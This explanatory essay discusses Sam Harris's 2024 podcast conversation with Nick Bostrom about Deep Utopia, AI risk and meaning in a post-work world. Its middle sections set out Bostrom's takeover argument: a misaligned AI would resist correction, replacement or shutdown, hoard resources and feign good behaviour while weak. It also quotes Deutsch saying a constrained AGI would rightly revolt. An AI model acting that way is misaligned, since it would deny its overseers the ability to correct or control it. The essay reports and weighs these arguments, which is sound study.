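# Sam Harris and Nick Bostrom on AI Utopia: The 2024 Making Sense Conversation about Deep Utopia

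## The two speakers and Bostrom's two books

On 30 September 2024 the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris released *AI Utopia*, episode 385 of his podcast *Making Sense*. His guest was the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Deep Utopia* had come out that March. They discussed what people would live for if someone built superintelligent AI safely and the world governed it well. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. They also discussed whether Bostrom, who had made his name with a book about the dangers of AI, had changed his mind about those dangers.

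Harris's free version of the episode stops after about 39 minutes, while the full version is listed at about 87. The episode page names about twenty topics, from the failure of alignment (alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend) to the ethics of small probabilities of large outcomes. A listener without the full version has to turn to Bostrom's books and other interviews for his views on many of these topics.

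Harris has a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA, and he is best known for books on religion, morality and free will. He came to AI as a commentator. His June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, condenses much of Bostrom's argument into fifteen minutes without naming him. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, lists the talk's three assumptions: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will go on improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. Harris argued that if all three are true, people will eventually build machines so much more competent than themselves that a slight divergence in goals could be fatal. He compared this to the way people treat ants, which nobody hates but which people destroy when they want to put up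 a building.

The talk also raises, almost as a joke, the question that the 2024 episode takes up. Harris asked the audience to imagine that the first superintelligence was perfectly safe. It would end drudgery and most intellectual work, leaving people free to play Frisbee and give each other massages. He then turned to the problems he thought more likely, which were mass unemployment, a few trillionaires, and rival states panicking at the rumour that a Silicon Valley company was about to win everything.

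Bostrom trained in physics and computational neuroscience as well as philosophy. The episode page introduces him as a professor at Oxford University and director of its Future of Humanity Institute, but this was out of date. According to Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, the institute closed in April 2024 and his professorship ended that year. The page's wording closely matches the biography that Bostrom (2024) posted with *Deep Utopia* at its launch in March, when it was still accurate, which probably explains the mistake. He now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded.

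### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and to general surprise it became a *New York Times* bestseller. Khatchadourian (2015), in the long *New Yorker* profile *The Doomsday Invention*, thought the book mattered less for new ideas than for bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of thought from the margins of academia. In an interview titled *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said he wanted people to take seriously that success in AI might be the most important event in history and might carry an existential risk. He also wanted to break the problem of control into pieces that researchers could work on.

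The risk in question is of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The publisher's summary of the book, from Oxford University Press, opens with an analogy. Humans dominate stronger animals because they are cleverer, so if machines came to surpass humans by a similar margin, humanity's fate would depend on what the machines wanted. The core of the argument then runs roughly like this:

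1. Almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal.
2. Almost any final goal gives an intelligent system reason to protect itself, keep its goals as they are, and gather resources.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore have both the motive and the means to stop people from correcting it.
4. So its makers have to solve the problem of controlling it before it becomes powerful.

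Bostrom had worked out the opening steps two years earlier in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), whose title he reused for a chapter of the book. He calls step 1 the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Someone can apply that skill to curing disease or to counting the grains of sand on a beach, and becoming more skilled wouldn't make them less interested in counting sand. He allows some exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple mind may not have room for complicated motives, and an intelligent one that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

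Bostrom's thesis could hold even if there are moral facts and fully grasping them would move a fully rational agent. It requires only that a system could plan superbly while lacking whatever further faculty moral understanding takes, which seems hard to rule out. This is his answer to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is morally right and act on it. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones people will build. On that question, the paper offers little beyond the remark that a machine devoted to calculating the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to make than one that values human welfare. Much of the case for pessimism depends on that remark, which is much less secure than the thesis itself.

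Step 2 is the instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate aims are useful for nearly any final one. An agent whose goal lies in the future has a reason to survive until then. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, since a later version of itself that wanted something else would stop pursuing it. Greater intelligence, better technology, matter and energy help with most projects. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent uses. A system that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check their number and quality, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the system has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop.

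The system acts without malice. People get in its way because, as Bostrom put it in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." He wrote that this reasoning applies most cleanly to a single superintelligence that has no serious rivals and has technology good enough to expand with little effort. Where several such systems compete, he wrote, nobody yet fully understands the strategic considerations. An observer who knows that a system will seek resources can still infer very little about how it will do so.

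Building an AI, watching how it behaves and fixing whatever goes wrong may not make it safe, because a system with bad goals may behave well for as long as that serves its goals. The pi-calculating machine cooperates with people while it predicts that cooperation will yield more decimals. If it later predicts that destroying them will yield more, its conduct changes at once, although its goal is the same. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so humanity would probably get only one attempt.

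Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Khatchadourian reported that Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and that another researcher compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, regarded the debate as religion under another name. At the time, AI systems could barely guide a robot through a door. Harris took up the Mars remark in his talk the following year. He argued that a distant date is reassuring only if we also know how long the safety work will take, and that nobody knew. This answers the objection about timing fairly well, but it would not persuade someone who doubted that intelligent machines will have the kind of fixed final goals Bostrom's argument requires.

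The book devotes much less space to success. In the preface, Bostrom acknowledged that people could in principle build a superintelligence that would protect human values, and that they would have strong reason to. When the book came out, the Oxford Martin School (2014) quoted him as saying that this was probably "the last challenge we will ever face", whether humanity succeeded or failed. If humanity succeeded, the machines would presumably handle any later challenges. Bostrom left the question of what people would then do with themselves for later.

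He had long been interested in that question, though. In 1997 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, part of a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome ageing and other limits of human biology, and in 2008 he published an essay in the form of a letter from a future utopia. Khatchadourian found him describing a future in which people conquer death and their descendants settle the universe, as well as futures in which humanity dies out. When the Financial Times interviewed him for *Artificial intelligence* (2016), he began with the technology's extraordinary promise, despite his reputation as a prophet of doom. The *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten presents the book as a break from his usual work, which is right about his books but less so about his interests.

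### The urn of invention

Harris and Bostrom had already recorded one conversation about existential risk in general. Harris (2019) released it on 18 March of that year as episode 151, *Will We Destroy the Future?* They discussed nuclear deterrence, the simulation argument, the asymmetry between happiness and suffering, and Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which bears directly on the 2024 episode.

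Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in *Global Policy* that November, compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a discovery or an invention, and it can't be put back once drawn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

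His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Eventually, people would have started destroying cities with these bombs.

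The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, meaning that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, which is well short of extinction. He considered it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

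Bostrom considered far stronger policing and global governance as a solution, which for some inventions would mean real-time surveillance of the entire world. Harris's topic list for the episode includes "the possible need for 'turnkey totalitarianism'", so the two men did discuss the danger of this solution.

For AI, this worry differs from the one in *Superintelligence*, which is about a machine that does not do what its makers want. In a vulnerable world, a perfectly obedient machine might be just as ruinous if it obeys one of the few people who want mass destruction. A good outcome seems to require both alignment and a world order able to handle what aligned machines can do.

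### The premise of *Deep Utopia*

Bostrom begins *Deep Utopia*, published on 27 March 2024, by assuming that AI goes right. On the book's current web page, he contrasts this with *Superintelligence*, which was about AI going wrong. He asks what the point of human existence would be if people developed the technology safely and ethically and made good use of its powers.

Technological maturity is the state in which a civilization has developed all, or nearly all, of the technologies now seen to be physically possible. A solved world has reached technological maturity and has also settled its political and governance problems as far as anyone can, so no practical problem still needs human work. People in such a world live in a post-instrumental condition, in which no practical purpose requires their effort because machines achieve every such purpose better.

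According to the distributor's description, the world of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* goes well beyond "full unemployment." The Astral Codex Ten review explains that Bostrom contrasts it with older utopias, which are mostly "shallow" ones where scarcity and illness remain but society copes with them better, for example through fair distribution or free health care. Their inhabitants still have plenty to do. In Bostrom's solved world, people can also redesign human nature, so they could even decide whether to keep the wish to be useful.

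*Deep Utopia* is an unusual book for a philosopher to write. In a review, Hammerton (2024) describes a series of fictional lectures that an older Bostrom gives over a week, with a chapter for each day. Students and a blackout interrupt the lectures, and a dean cuts one short. There are handouts and assigned readings, many of them allegories. Three friends who have gatecrashed the course argue about it afterwards at the public baths. The book is 525 pages long, and Hammerton, who mostly enjoyed it, warned that Bostrom tries out ideas and hedges on several key questions where another author would defend a thesis. It is therefore risky to quote any one line as Bostrom's settled opinion, including on meaning.

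Hammerton finds two reasons in the book's opening pages for spending so long on a problem that humanity will be lucky to have. The first is that civilization seems to be nearing a point at which it will have to choose what sort of future it wants, and it would do better to have thought about the choice beforehand. The second is that extreme cases are useful for examining values, much as a particle accelerator is for examining matter. They remove every practical reason for doing something, so we can see whether any reason is left. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never returns to these motives, so many readers may finish the book unconvinced that the problem deserved such long treatment. The second reason seems stronger because it holds even if nobody ever reaches a solved world.

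In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom assumes that AI development goes well so he can ask what comes next, and he could do so even if he thought it unlikely. The book's cheerful subject therefore isn't evidence that he had stopped worrying about AI by 2024, and Harris asked him directly about the risk.

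## What Bostrom said about AI risk in September 2024

Early in the conversation, Harris and Bostrom discussed what had surprised them in the ten years since *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought events had gone roughly as he expected, perhaps slightly faster, but he had not foreseen how humanlike AI systems would be. He had said much the same in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview released five weeks earlier, where he judged that *Superintelligence* had "held up really well". He gave the example that a user could get better work out of a language model with a little pep talk, such as telling it that the user's job depended on the answer. He said that would probably have seemed ridiculous ten or twenty years before.

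Bostrom's 2014 argument implies that a system's humanlike manner is weak evidence about its goals. That manner still gives some reason to doubt that the first powerful systems will closely resemble a machine whose only goal is to calculate more decimals of pi.

Harris was more surprised that the companies had connected their most advanced systems to the internet from the start, after people who worried about AI had spent years discussing whether anyone could keep such a system sealed off. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a podcast with the physicist David Deutsch, Harris (2016) had still pictured the danger as "an angry little god in a box".

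Bostrom said that his P(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, had not changed much. In 2014 he wrote mainly about alignment, but he now also stressed governance, the treatment of digital minds that have moral status, and the risk that humanity never builds superintelligence.

He had told Clearer Thinking about the first two additions. He sees alignment as a technical problem that needs a clever solution from people who are good at mathematics and computer science. Governance has no such solution and takes continuous effort by many people to stop others from using obedient AI for war or oppression. It may also take regulation to get alignment solved in time. With digital minds, someone has to work out which ones have morally relevant attributes, and then people have to act on the findings.

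"Not much" describes a change in Bostrom's estimate without giving the estimate itself. When Clearer Thinking's host asked how likely humanity was to draw a black ball from the urn of invention, Bostrom said he didn't know exactly. P(doom), as people usually define it, covers harm caused by AI, so it excludes the danger of never building superintelligence. Bostrom could therefore keep the same estimate of the danger from AI and still become more favourable to going ahead, because he had come to see more danger in holding back.

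He also admitted to a "degree of fatalism" about how hard the problems are. Nobody chooses how hard alignment is. If it is easy, an ordinary effort will probably be enough, and if it is hard enough, no effort the world is likely to make will succeed. Extra work changes the outcome only if the difficulty falls somewhere between, and nobody knows how likely that is. This may help explain why his estimate changed so little over ten years, but it is not a reason to do less, because the difficulty could fall in the range where extra work matters.

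### Why never building it could be a catastrophe

Harris describes this part of the conversation as being about "twin concerns", the failure of alignment and the failure to make progress. The pairing seems odd at first, because if nobody builds superintelligence, it can't kill anyone and life continues.

But a permanent loss of potential also counts as an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom thinks most of humanity's potential lies beyond technological maturity, in lives far longer and better than present ones. A civilization that never reached maturity would lose all of that potential. Arena's *A Solved World*, a review of *Deep Utopia*, describes long-term technological stagnation as an existential risk only slightly preferable to extinction. A more practical reason, which Bostrom gave to Clearer Thinking, is that AI, unlike other existential risks, could protect humanity against many of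 the others if it goes well.

Two of his other remarks in that interview weaken the case a little. He allowed that people could in principle get most or almost all of the same benefits without advanced AI, by writing separate software for every task over unlimited time, though he thought this unrealistic. So giving up superintelligence would be catastrophic only if that slow route is impractical or if something else destroys civilization along the way. He also said that what counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on values, especially with AI. He would find it a bit of a letdown if humans in their present form kept doing the same things for millions of years. Plenty of people would call that a success, and they need not accept that the two failures are comparable.

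The claim is also about *never* building it. A twenty-year pause would destroy little of a future that might last millions of years, unless the pause became permanent or something went wrong in the meantime. A reviewer for the blog Bayesian Investor guessed that Bostrom had written *Deep Utopia* to limit the risk of a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. This is only a guess, but it fits the new emphasis.

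### Deutsch and the teenagers

Harris finds the sceptics' counter-arguments empty and wanted to know why smart people don't see the risk. He cited Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation and who compares AIs to teenagers. Deutsch has never said that AI is harmless, though the comparison alone makes him sound as if he thinks so. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he wrote that artificial general intelligences, or AGIs, "could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are."

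Deutsch uses "AGI" to mean a program that creates new explanations, as people do. His argument starts from the result in the theory of computation that any computer that can perform a certain basic set of operations can do whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He thinks that the brain is such a computer and that thinking is computation, so he concludes that an AGI could not have thoughts that are forever beyond people in the way that human thoughts are beyond chickens. An AGI could think faster and remember more, but people could use the same hardware to catch up.

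In the 2016 podcast, Harris argued that if the artificial teenagers think a million times faster than their parents, a week of scheming gives them about 20,000 years' worth of thought. Deutsch answered that they would be one year ahead before they were 20,000 years ahead, and at that point people could adopt their better ideas and argue them out of the worse ones. He added that the technology for thinking that fast would also come in stages, and people could add it to their own brains. Harris asked what would happen if building a superhuman AI turned out to be easier than connecting one to a brain. Deutsch thought this implausible. The theory of computation shows that people could eventually catch up, but it can't settle Harris's question of whether they would have time.

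Deutsch also rejects the idea that a mind has a fixed final goal. People are born afraid of heights, for example, but some take up parachuting. He thinks moral ideas grow as scientific ones do, by people finding and correcting errors. He also thinks an AGI would start with the morality of the society that made it, because its makers have no other culture to give it. If they shackle it instead, he expects a slave revolt, "and quite rightly so". He would give AGIs full rights and bring them up as members of an open society.

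The best objection to this came from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who isn't worried about AI takeover and considers the paperclip scenario preposterous. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Walker, Pinker asked why a powerful computer would mind being a slave, given that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence. Bostrom makes the same claim in his orthogonality thesis but uses it to support the opposite conclusion. Deutsch replied that a creative system can't also be obedient. He gave the example of a machine built in 1900 to find new sources of electricity but made incapable of thinking about uranium. It could never have invented nuclear power, and nobody at the time would have known that it needed to think about uranium. Pinker agreed that the machine would need unrestricted knowledge, but he didn't see why it would need unrestricted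 goals. Deutsch said that it would have to choose between lines of research, and so would need values that it could change.

The uranium example seems to show less than Deutsch wants. A machine whose goal is electricity must be able to drop steam and take up uranium, but it can do that without changing its goal. Deutsch needs a further argument that creativity eventually changes even the goal that all the others serve. People do seem to change in this way, and perhaps every creative mind would.

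Deutsch concedes a good deal when pressed. Harris asked in 2016 whether people could decide to build a paperclip maximizer. Deutsch said that society has imperfect ways to prevent this, and that he wasn't claiming there is "some magical force for good that will prevent bad things happening". He accepted Harris's distinction between what must be so and what people can achieve if they make the right choices, and put a good outcome in the second category. In the dialogue with Pinker, he estimated that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. That record is impressive, but it comes from raising human children, and the dispute is about whether it carries over to AGIs.

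Deutsch thinks none of this applies to the AI that companies now sell. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he said that language models had perhaps doubled his writing speed, that he hoped they would go much further, and that their direction was "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. He had told Walker that AGI safety research was like safety research on starships, which nobody yet knows how to build. But according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he agreed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a model would give convincing evidence of general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem. The programme of the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* lists a discussion with him on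 30 July 2026 about the limitations of the language-model approach, so he presumably still has doubts about it.

Harris and Deutsch are therefore partly talking about different machines. Bostrom's argument requires a system that is very good at predicting and planning, which need not be a person in Deutsch's sense. Deutsch's answer, in the 2019 essay, is that forcing creativity into a single narrow channel makes a mind worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, so a monomaniac would tend to fail. This assumes that machines can get only so far without being creative in his sense, which looks less plausible the more such machines accomplish. Still, it is a substantive argument, not an "empty" one.

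Bostrom was milder about the sceptics than Harris. He pointed out that developers can control software in ways they couldn't control a new species. They can stop a program, copy it, test the copies, look inside it and change what they find. This is a reason for some optimism about alignment. It also counts against the comparison with teenagers, because parents can't do any of this to their children. But Deutsch would say that using these controls on an AGI would provoke a revolt. Bostrom can't entirely dismiss that objection, because he worries about digital minds himself. If some of these programs have moral status, then methods that make them safer for people may also wrong them.

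### The bucking beast and the knots

Bostrom doubts that anybody now has the control that people talk about losing to AI. He compared humanity's present position to riding a "bucking beast". Such a rider can't assume that staying put is safe, and Bostrom argued that people should compare the risk of building superintelligence with the risks of the course the world is already on.

He then asked which of the world's troubles technology would cure. Poverty is the easy case because it comes largely from people being unable to produce enough. Machines that can make nearly everything cheaply would do much to end it, even if the distribution stayed unfair. War is harder, because two states that can't trust each other today still can't when both have better weapons, and a new weapon may give one of them a reason to strike first. Bostrom calls this a knotty problem, meaning one that better technology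 does not make easier and may make worse, because the solution depends on coordination.

Population is another example. In *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a review for the *Times of Israel*, Smith reports Bostrom's argument that because land is finite, a world in which everyone lives in luxury would need to limit its population across borders. In an older essay that Smith quotes, Bostrom wrote that even rapid space colonization could not keep up with uploads (minds running on computers) if they were free to multiply.

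Knots matter because of path dependence, meaning that where a civilization ends up can depend on the route it took as well as on what it can build. Two worlds might reach technological maturity with identical machines, one free and the other under a dictatorship those machines have made permanent. Past dictators eventually died, and they needed soldiers and informers, who could desert. In Clearer Thinking, Bostrom described how AI is changing this reliance on people. Governments have been able to record everyone's phone calls for decades, but they needed a human analyst to read through what any one person had said. He thought current AI could already analyse what everybody says and writes, infer what they think of the government, and feed the result into a system of penalties.

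Some problems may therefore have to be solved early. Smith quotes a line from *Deep Utopia* about acting before technological progress "pulls the knots so tight that no fingers can untie them". When Clearer Thinking's host asked Bostrom what people could do now to improve global coordination, he had little to suggest, and thought that if there were an easy way, someone would probably have taken it. But he told the host that AI was the most likely route to a world coordinated at the highest level, either because one actor becomes strong enough to impose itself or because new tools make agreements easier to reach. He also wasn't sure that universal surveillance would be bad. He said he sympathized with the punks against the state, but a world where everyone can see everyone's record might also resemble a friendly village, with no crime and nowhere for a fraudster to find new victims.

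The comparison with the present course is a powerful argument against never building superintelligence. Suppose that other dangers give civilization a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction every year, and that only superintelligence could remove them. Without it, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Almost any gamble on AI would be better than that, unless people found another way to reduce the yearly risk.

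The case against waiting is much weaker. Let *r* be the yearly risk from other dangers, *p* the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if people build it now, and *q* the chance if they build it after *T* more years of safety work. Waiting gives civilization a better chance of survival if

(1 − *r*)^*T* × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

When *r* is 0.1 per cent a year and *p* is 20 per cent, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI to 19 per cent. When *r* is 2 per cent a year, the same delay has to lower that risk to about 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a person can accept everything Bostrom said about the beast and still want to go slowly.

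The yearly risk also depends partly on AI itself. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that if there is a black ball in the urn, it will probably come from something that intermediate AI makes possible, such as a tool for designing biological weapons. A pause that left such tools available to everyone could be dangerous, while one that also slowed their development would lower the yearly risk. The calculation also leaves out the people who would die of old age or illness during the delay, whom a superintelligence might have saved. Bostrom made them central to a 2026 paper on timing.

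## Meaning and purpose in a solved world

Harris and Bostrom both found it odd that people welcome nearly every improvement on its own but recoil from the utopia these improvements add up to. Harris's example was Aubrey de Grey, a biomedical researcher who campaigns for an end to ageing. Most people would like cures for cancer, heart disease and dementia, but many balk when de Grey proposes to cure ageing as a whole. Bostrom described a series of labour-saving steps that starts with the television remote control and ends with direct stimulation of the brain. No step looks much worse than the one before, yet few people like where the series ends.

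Recoiling from the end result seems easier to defend in Bostrom's example of labour-saving devices than in Harris's example of curing the diseases of ageing. A life without ageing is not very different from a life without each of its diseases, so someone who wants every cure but not the combined result has probably made a mistake. In 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord published a test for such mistakes. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to have more of something should say whether it would be good to have less, and if not, why the present amount is best. Few opponents of longer lives want shorter ones, so they would have to explain why the present lifespan is best. But labour-saving devices are worth having partly because they free time for other things, and the last step in Bostrom's series removes those other things, so a person can consistently want every earlier step and refuse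 the last.

### Keynes and the end of work

The economist John Maynard Keynes worried about the same outcome. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. By then, if there were no major wars and no major growth in population, humanity would have solved or nearly solved the struggle for subsistence. He suggested "a fifteen-hour week", in shifts of three hours. The transcript of the Harris episode says four hours a week, apparently by mistake.

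People can divide such gains between goods and leisure. In Bostrom's example, if output per hour rises eightfold, they can work a quarter as long and still have twice as much. Full-time American workers put in about 47 hours a week in 1930, roughly three times Keynes's fifteen. If Keynes meant that people would work fifteen hours and also have eight times as much, output per hour would have to rise about 25-fold.

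Output has since grown roughly as Keynes expected, but working hours have fallen much less than he predicted. He gave part of the explanation himself when he wrote that some needs are absolute, while others come from wanting to be superior to one's neighbours and may be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living.

He also saw the fifteen hours as a way to share out the remaining work, because most people would be unhappy with none. He believed evolution had fitted humans to struggle for subsistence, so ending that struggle would deprive them of their "traditional purpose", and he thought of the adjustment "with dread".

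### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom considers progressively greater losses of useful work. In the mildest case, machines take some jobs and people do others. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed *Deep Utopia* on his blog Bayesian Investor, notes that Bostrom leaves open whether wages would then rise or fall. The economist Tyler Cowen expects something like this mild case. In *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), he argued that many jobs would still require humans because of comparative advantage, and that total leisure would probably grow. He said that AI had so far made him busier, and that he expected people to be exhausted by too much meaning rather than to have too little.

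Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize. This implies that people would still have something to sell, but they might not earn enough to live on, because a robot might eventually do the same job better and faster for less than the cost of a person's food.

In Bostrom's next layer, all jobs disappear except those where buyers care that a human did the work. A customer who wants a handmade pot, for example, won't accept an identical one from a machine. Bostrom calls this loss of the need for paid work shallow redundancy and regards it as "relatively superficial". His remedy is a culture that teaches people to use leisure well, through hobbies, art, sport, nature, conversation and spiritual life. Hammerton found this part of the book especially persuasive, partly because of its historical examples.

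There is evidence that people can live well without jobs. Children, many retired people and some of the rich don't earn a living, and few people think children's lives are pointless for that reason. But Keynes called the rich of his day an "advance guard" for everyone else and judged that most of them had "failed disastrously". He was writing about those with an independent income and no associations, duties or ties, so isolation may have harmed them as much as idleness did.

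Brennan (2026), in *Blahtopias*, quotes the writer Clara Collier on another leisured class, the courtiers of Louis XIV at Versailles. One of them, Saint-Simon, spent much of his life in lawsuits over matters such as what magistrates could wear on their heads in front of dukes. Brennan fears that AI will bring worlds that are not terrible but "just kind of blah", where unusually curious and independent people flourish while most others take the easiest path. Versailles is an imperfect test, because the king rewarded attendance at court, which gave courtiers a reason to intrigue, but people would still want rank if work were abolished.

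Children, retired people and the rich also still need to make some effort. Children have to learn, and even a billionaire who wants to be fit has to exercise. Deep redundancy means that no human effort is needed for anything, including leisure projects such as getting fit. In Bostrom's examples, tiny robots condition a person's body during sleep, and AI edits new skills directly into the brain, a technique whose prospects he discusses in a five-page handout. The experience of these groups is therefore fairly good evidence about life without jobs but very weak evidence about life under deep redundancy.

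### Pleasure and rich experience

Harris lists several topics for the subscriber-only part of the conversation, including plugging into something like the Matrix, pure hedonism, the asymmetry between pleasure and pain, artificial purpose, and altering human values in the brain. The sources for both men's views on these subjects are Bostrom's book and their earlier writings, not the episode.

Bostrom's most basic answer to deep redundancy is that life could feel extraordinarily good. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander treats this as the least a solved world would offer. Anyone who found nothing better to do could have perfect bliss through safe brain stimulation. Bostrom asks readers not to sneer at this, since they are judging it by drugs and other poor substitutes. The bliss could be as varied as the joy of a first child's birth and the excitement of a great discovery, and it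 could include a feeling of deep meaning. That would take care of boredom, but people are still bothered that someone might feel their life was meaningful and be wrong.

A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself, wouldn't be bothered by a lack of purpose. Harris's published view is close to this but broader. In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), he argued that morality concerns the well-being of conscious creatures, and that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad if anything is.

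Pain seems to have more force than pleasure, since few people would accept an hour of the worst agony in return for an hour of the greatest joy. Natural selection may have favoured more extreme pain than pleasure because an animal can lose its whole future to a predator in seconds but can hardly ever gain as much so quickly. If so, the asymmetry results from how nervous systems happened to evolve, and people who could redesign them might remove it.

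Bostrom has written about changing both pleasure and pain. His 2008 "Letter from Utopia" describes pleasures far beyond what humans can feel now. People born unable to feel pain often have health problems, so something has to protect the body from injury, but it may not have to be painful. McCluskey quotes Bostrom's idea of an "exoskin", a layer of sensors too thin to feel that would pull a hand off a hot plate without any suffering.

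Besides feeling bliss, Bostrom says, people with enhanced minds could appreciate art and science far more deeply than anyone can now. Over a billion years they might exhaust what is worth appreciating, but he suggests they could then adjust their standards of interest slightly so that finer distinctions mattered to them. He also points out that some pleasures don't fade with repetition. The 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

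Hammerton objects that Bostrom suggests these riches might compensate for lost meaning without explaining how to weigh one against the other. The omission matters because different ways of weighing them can give opposite answers. If the worth of a life is the value of its experiences plus the value of its meaning, enough good experience makes up for any loss of meaning. If the two values are multiplied instead, a life with no meaning is worth nothing, however good it feels.

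People may also doubt that a simulated life could be meaningful. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its users any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse, because they want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument is relevant to part of this doubt. He assumed that a mind running on a computer could be conscious, and concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilizations run simulations of their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. He thought that people who accepted the last possibility should carry on much as before. This suggests that a life can be worth living even if its surroundings are digital.

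But Nozick's user is also alone, surrounded by convincing imitations of people rather than friends. Two friends who meet in a virtual world still have a friendship. Brennan worries about a milder form of this isolation, in which each person watches AI-generated material that nobody else sees, and people have little left to say to each other.

### Artificial purpose

For people who want to strive as well as enjoy themselves, Bostrom proposes artificial purpose, a goal or challenge created deliberately to give them a reason to strive. Games and sports already work this way. A climber could hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, but that would defeat the point of climbing it. In a solved world, AI could design tasks that challenge even people with enhanced abilities.

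Alexander doubts that sport would survive. A weightlifter's results depend on biology and training, and a civilization that fully understood both could calculate in advance how much each person would lift. If people could also buy better bodies, the rules would have to define which advantages were fair, and competitors would win mainly by exploiting those rules. He admits that team games would be harder to predict. People still play chess although machines beat everyone, which gives some reason for optimism. But this doesn't fully answer Alexander, because chess players today can't look up the result of a game against another human beforehand.

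Some people want their efforts to matter to somebody else. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber would be saving someone from sadness. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and that seems right. A more natural example is a team playing for a community that cares about the result.

Ritual and tradition look more promising. No machine can fast for a believer, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, a robot can't do that for them. A machine can take over any task where only the result matters, but not one where part of the point is that a particular person does it. Much of friendship and family life is like this, and McCluskey reports that Bostrom spends much of the book on the purposes people can find in one another.

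Alexander also worries that greatly enhanced minds might discover which religion, if any, is true. If none is, there would be nothing to worship, and if one is, going to church might become like doing one's taxes. This objection doesn't apply to the grandmother's case, because her wish gives her family a reason whatever the truth about God.

Bostrom suggests, then drops, the idea of zones where utopia's protections do not apply. Alexander liked this suggestion best. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would really die. Alexander asks what should happen if the climber changes their mind on the way down, and whether the law should allow zones with no safe word. He goes further than Bostrom by imagining people who erase their memories and live for a while as Napoleon.

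Alexander also complains that none of the several short stories in Bostrom's book is set in utopia. He wasn't sure he could write a utopian story himself about lives that outsiders would recognize as happy and meaningful. Trying to write one is a reasonable test of whether Bostrom's ideas fit together, but it is probably too strict a test of whether the lives would be good, because stories need trouble and many people have been happiest in years too uneventful for a good novel.

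### Meaning without usefulness

Someone could feel bliss, enjoy art and climb Everest and still ask what the point was. Bostrom turns to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a leading writer on meaning in life. According to Hammerton, Metz's theory requires a meaningful life to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that life under deep redundancy would fail this requirement. But he argues that people could still orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has now, and he asks why that shouldn't be enough.

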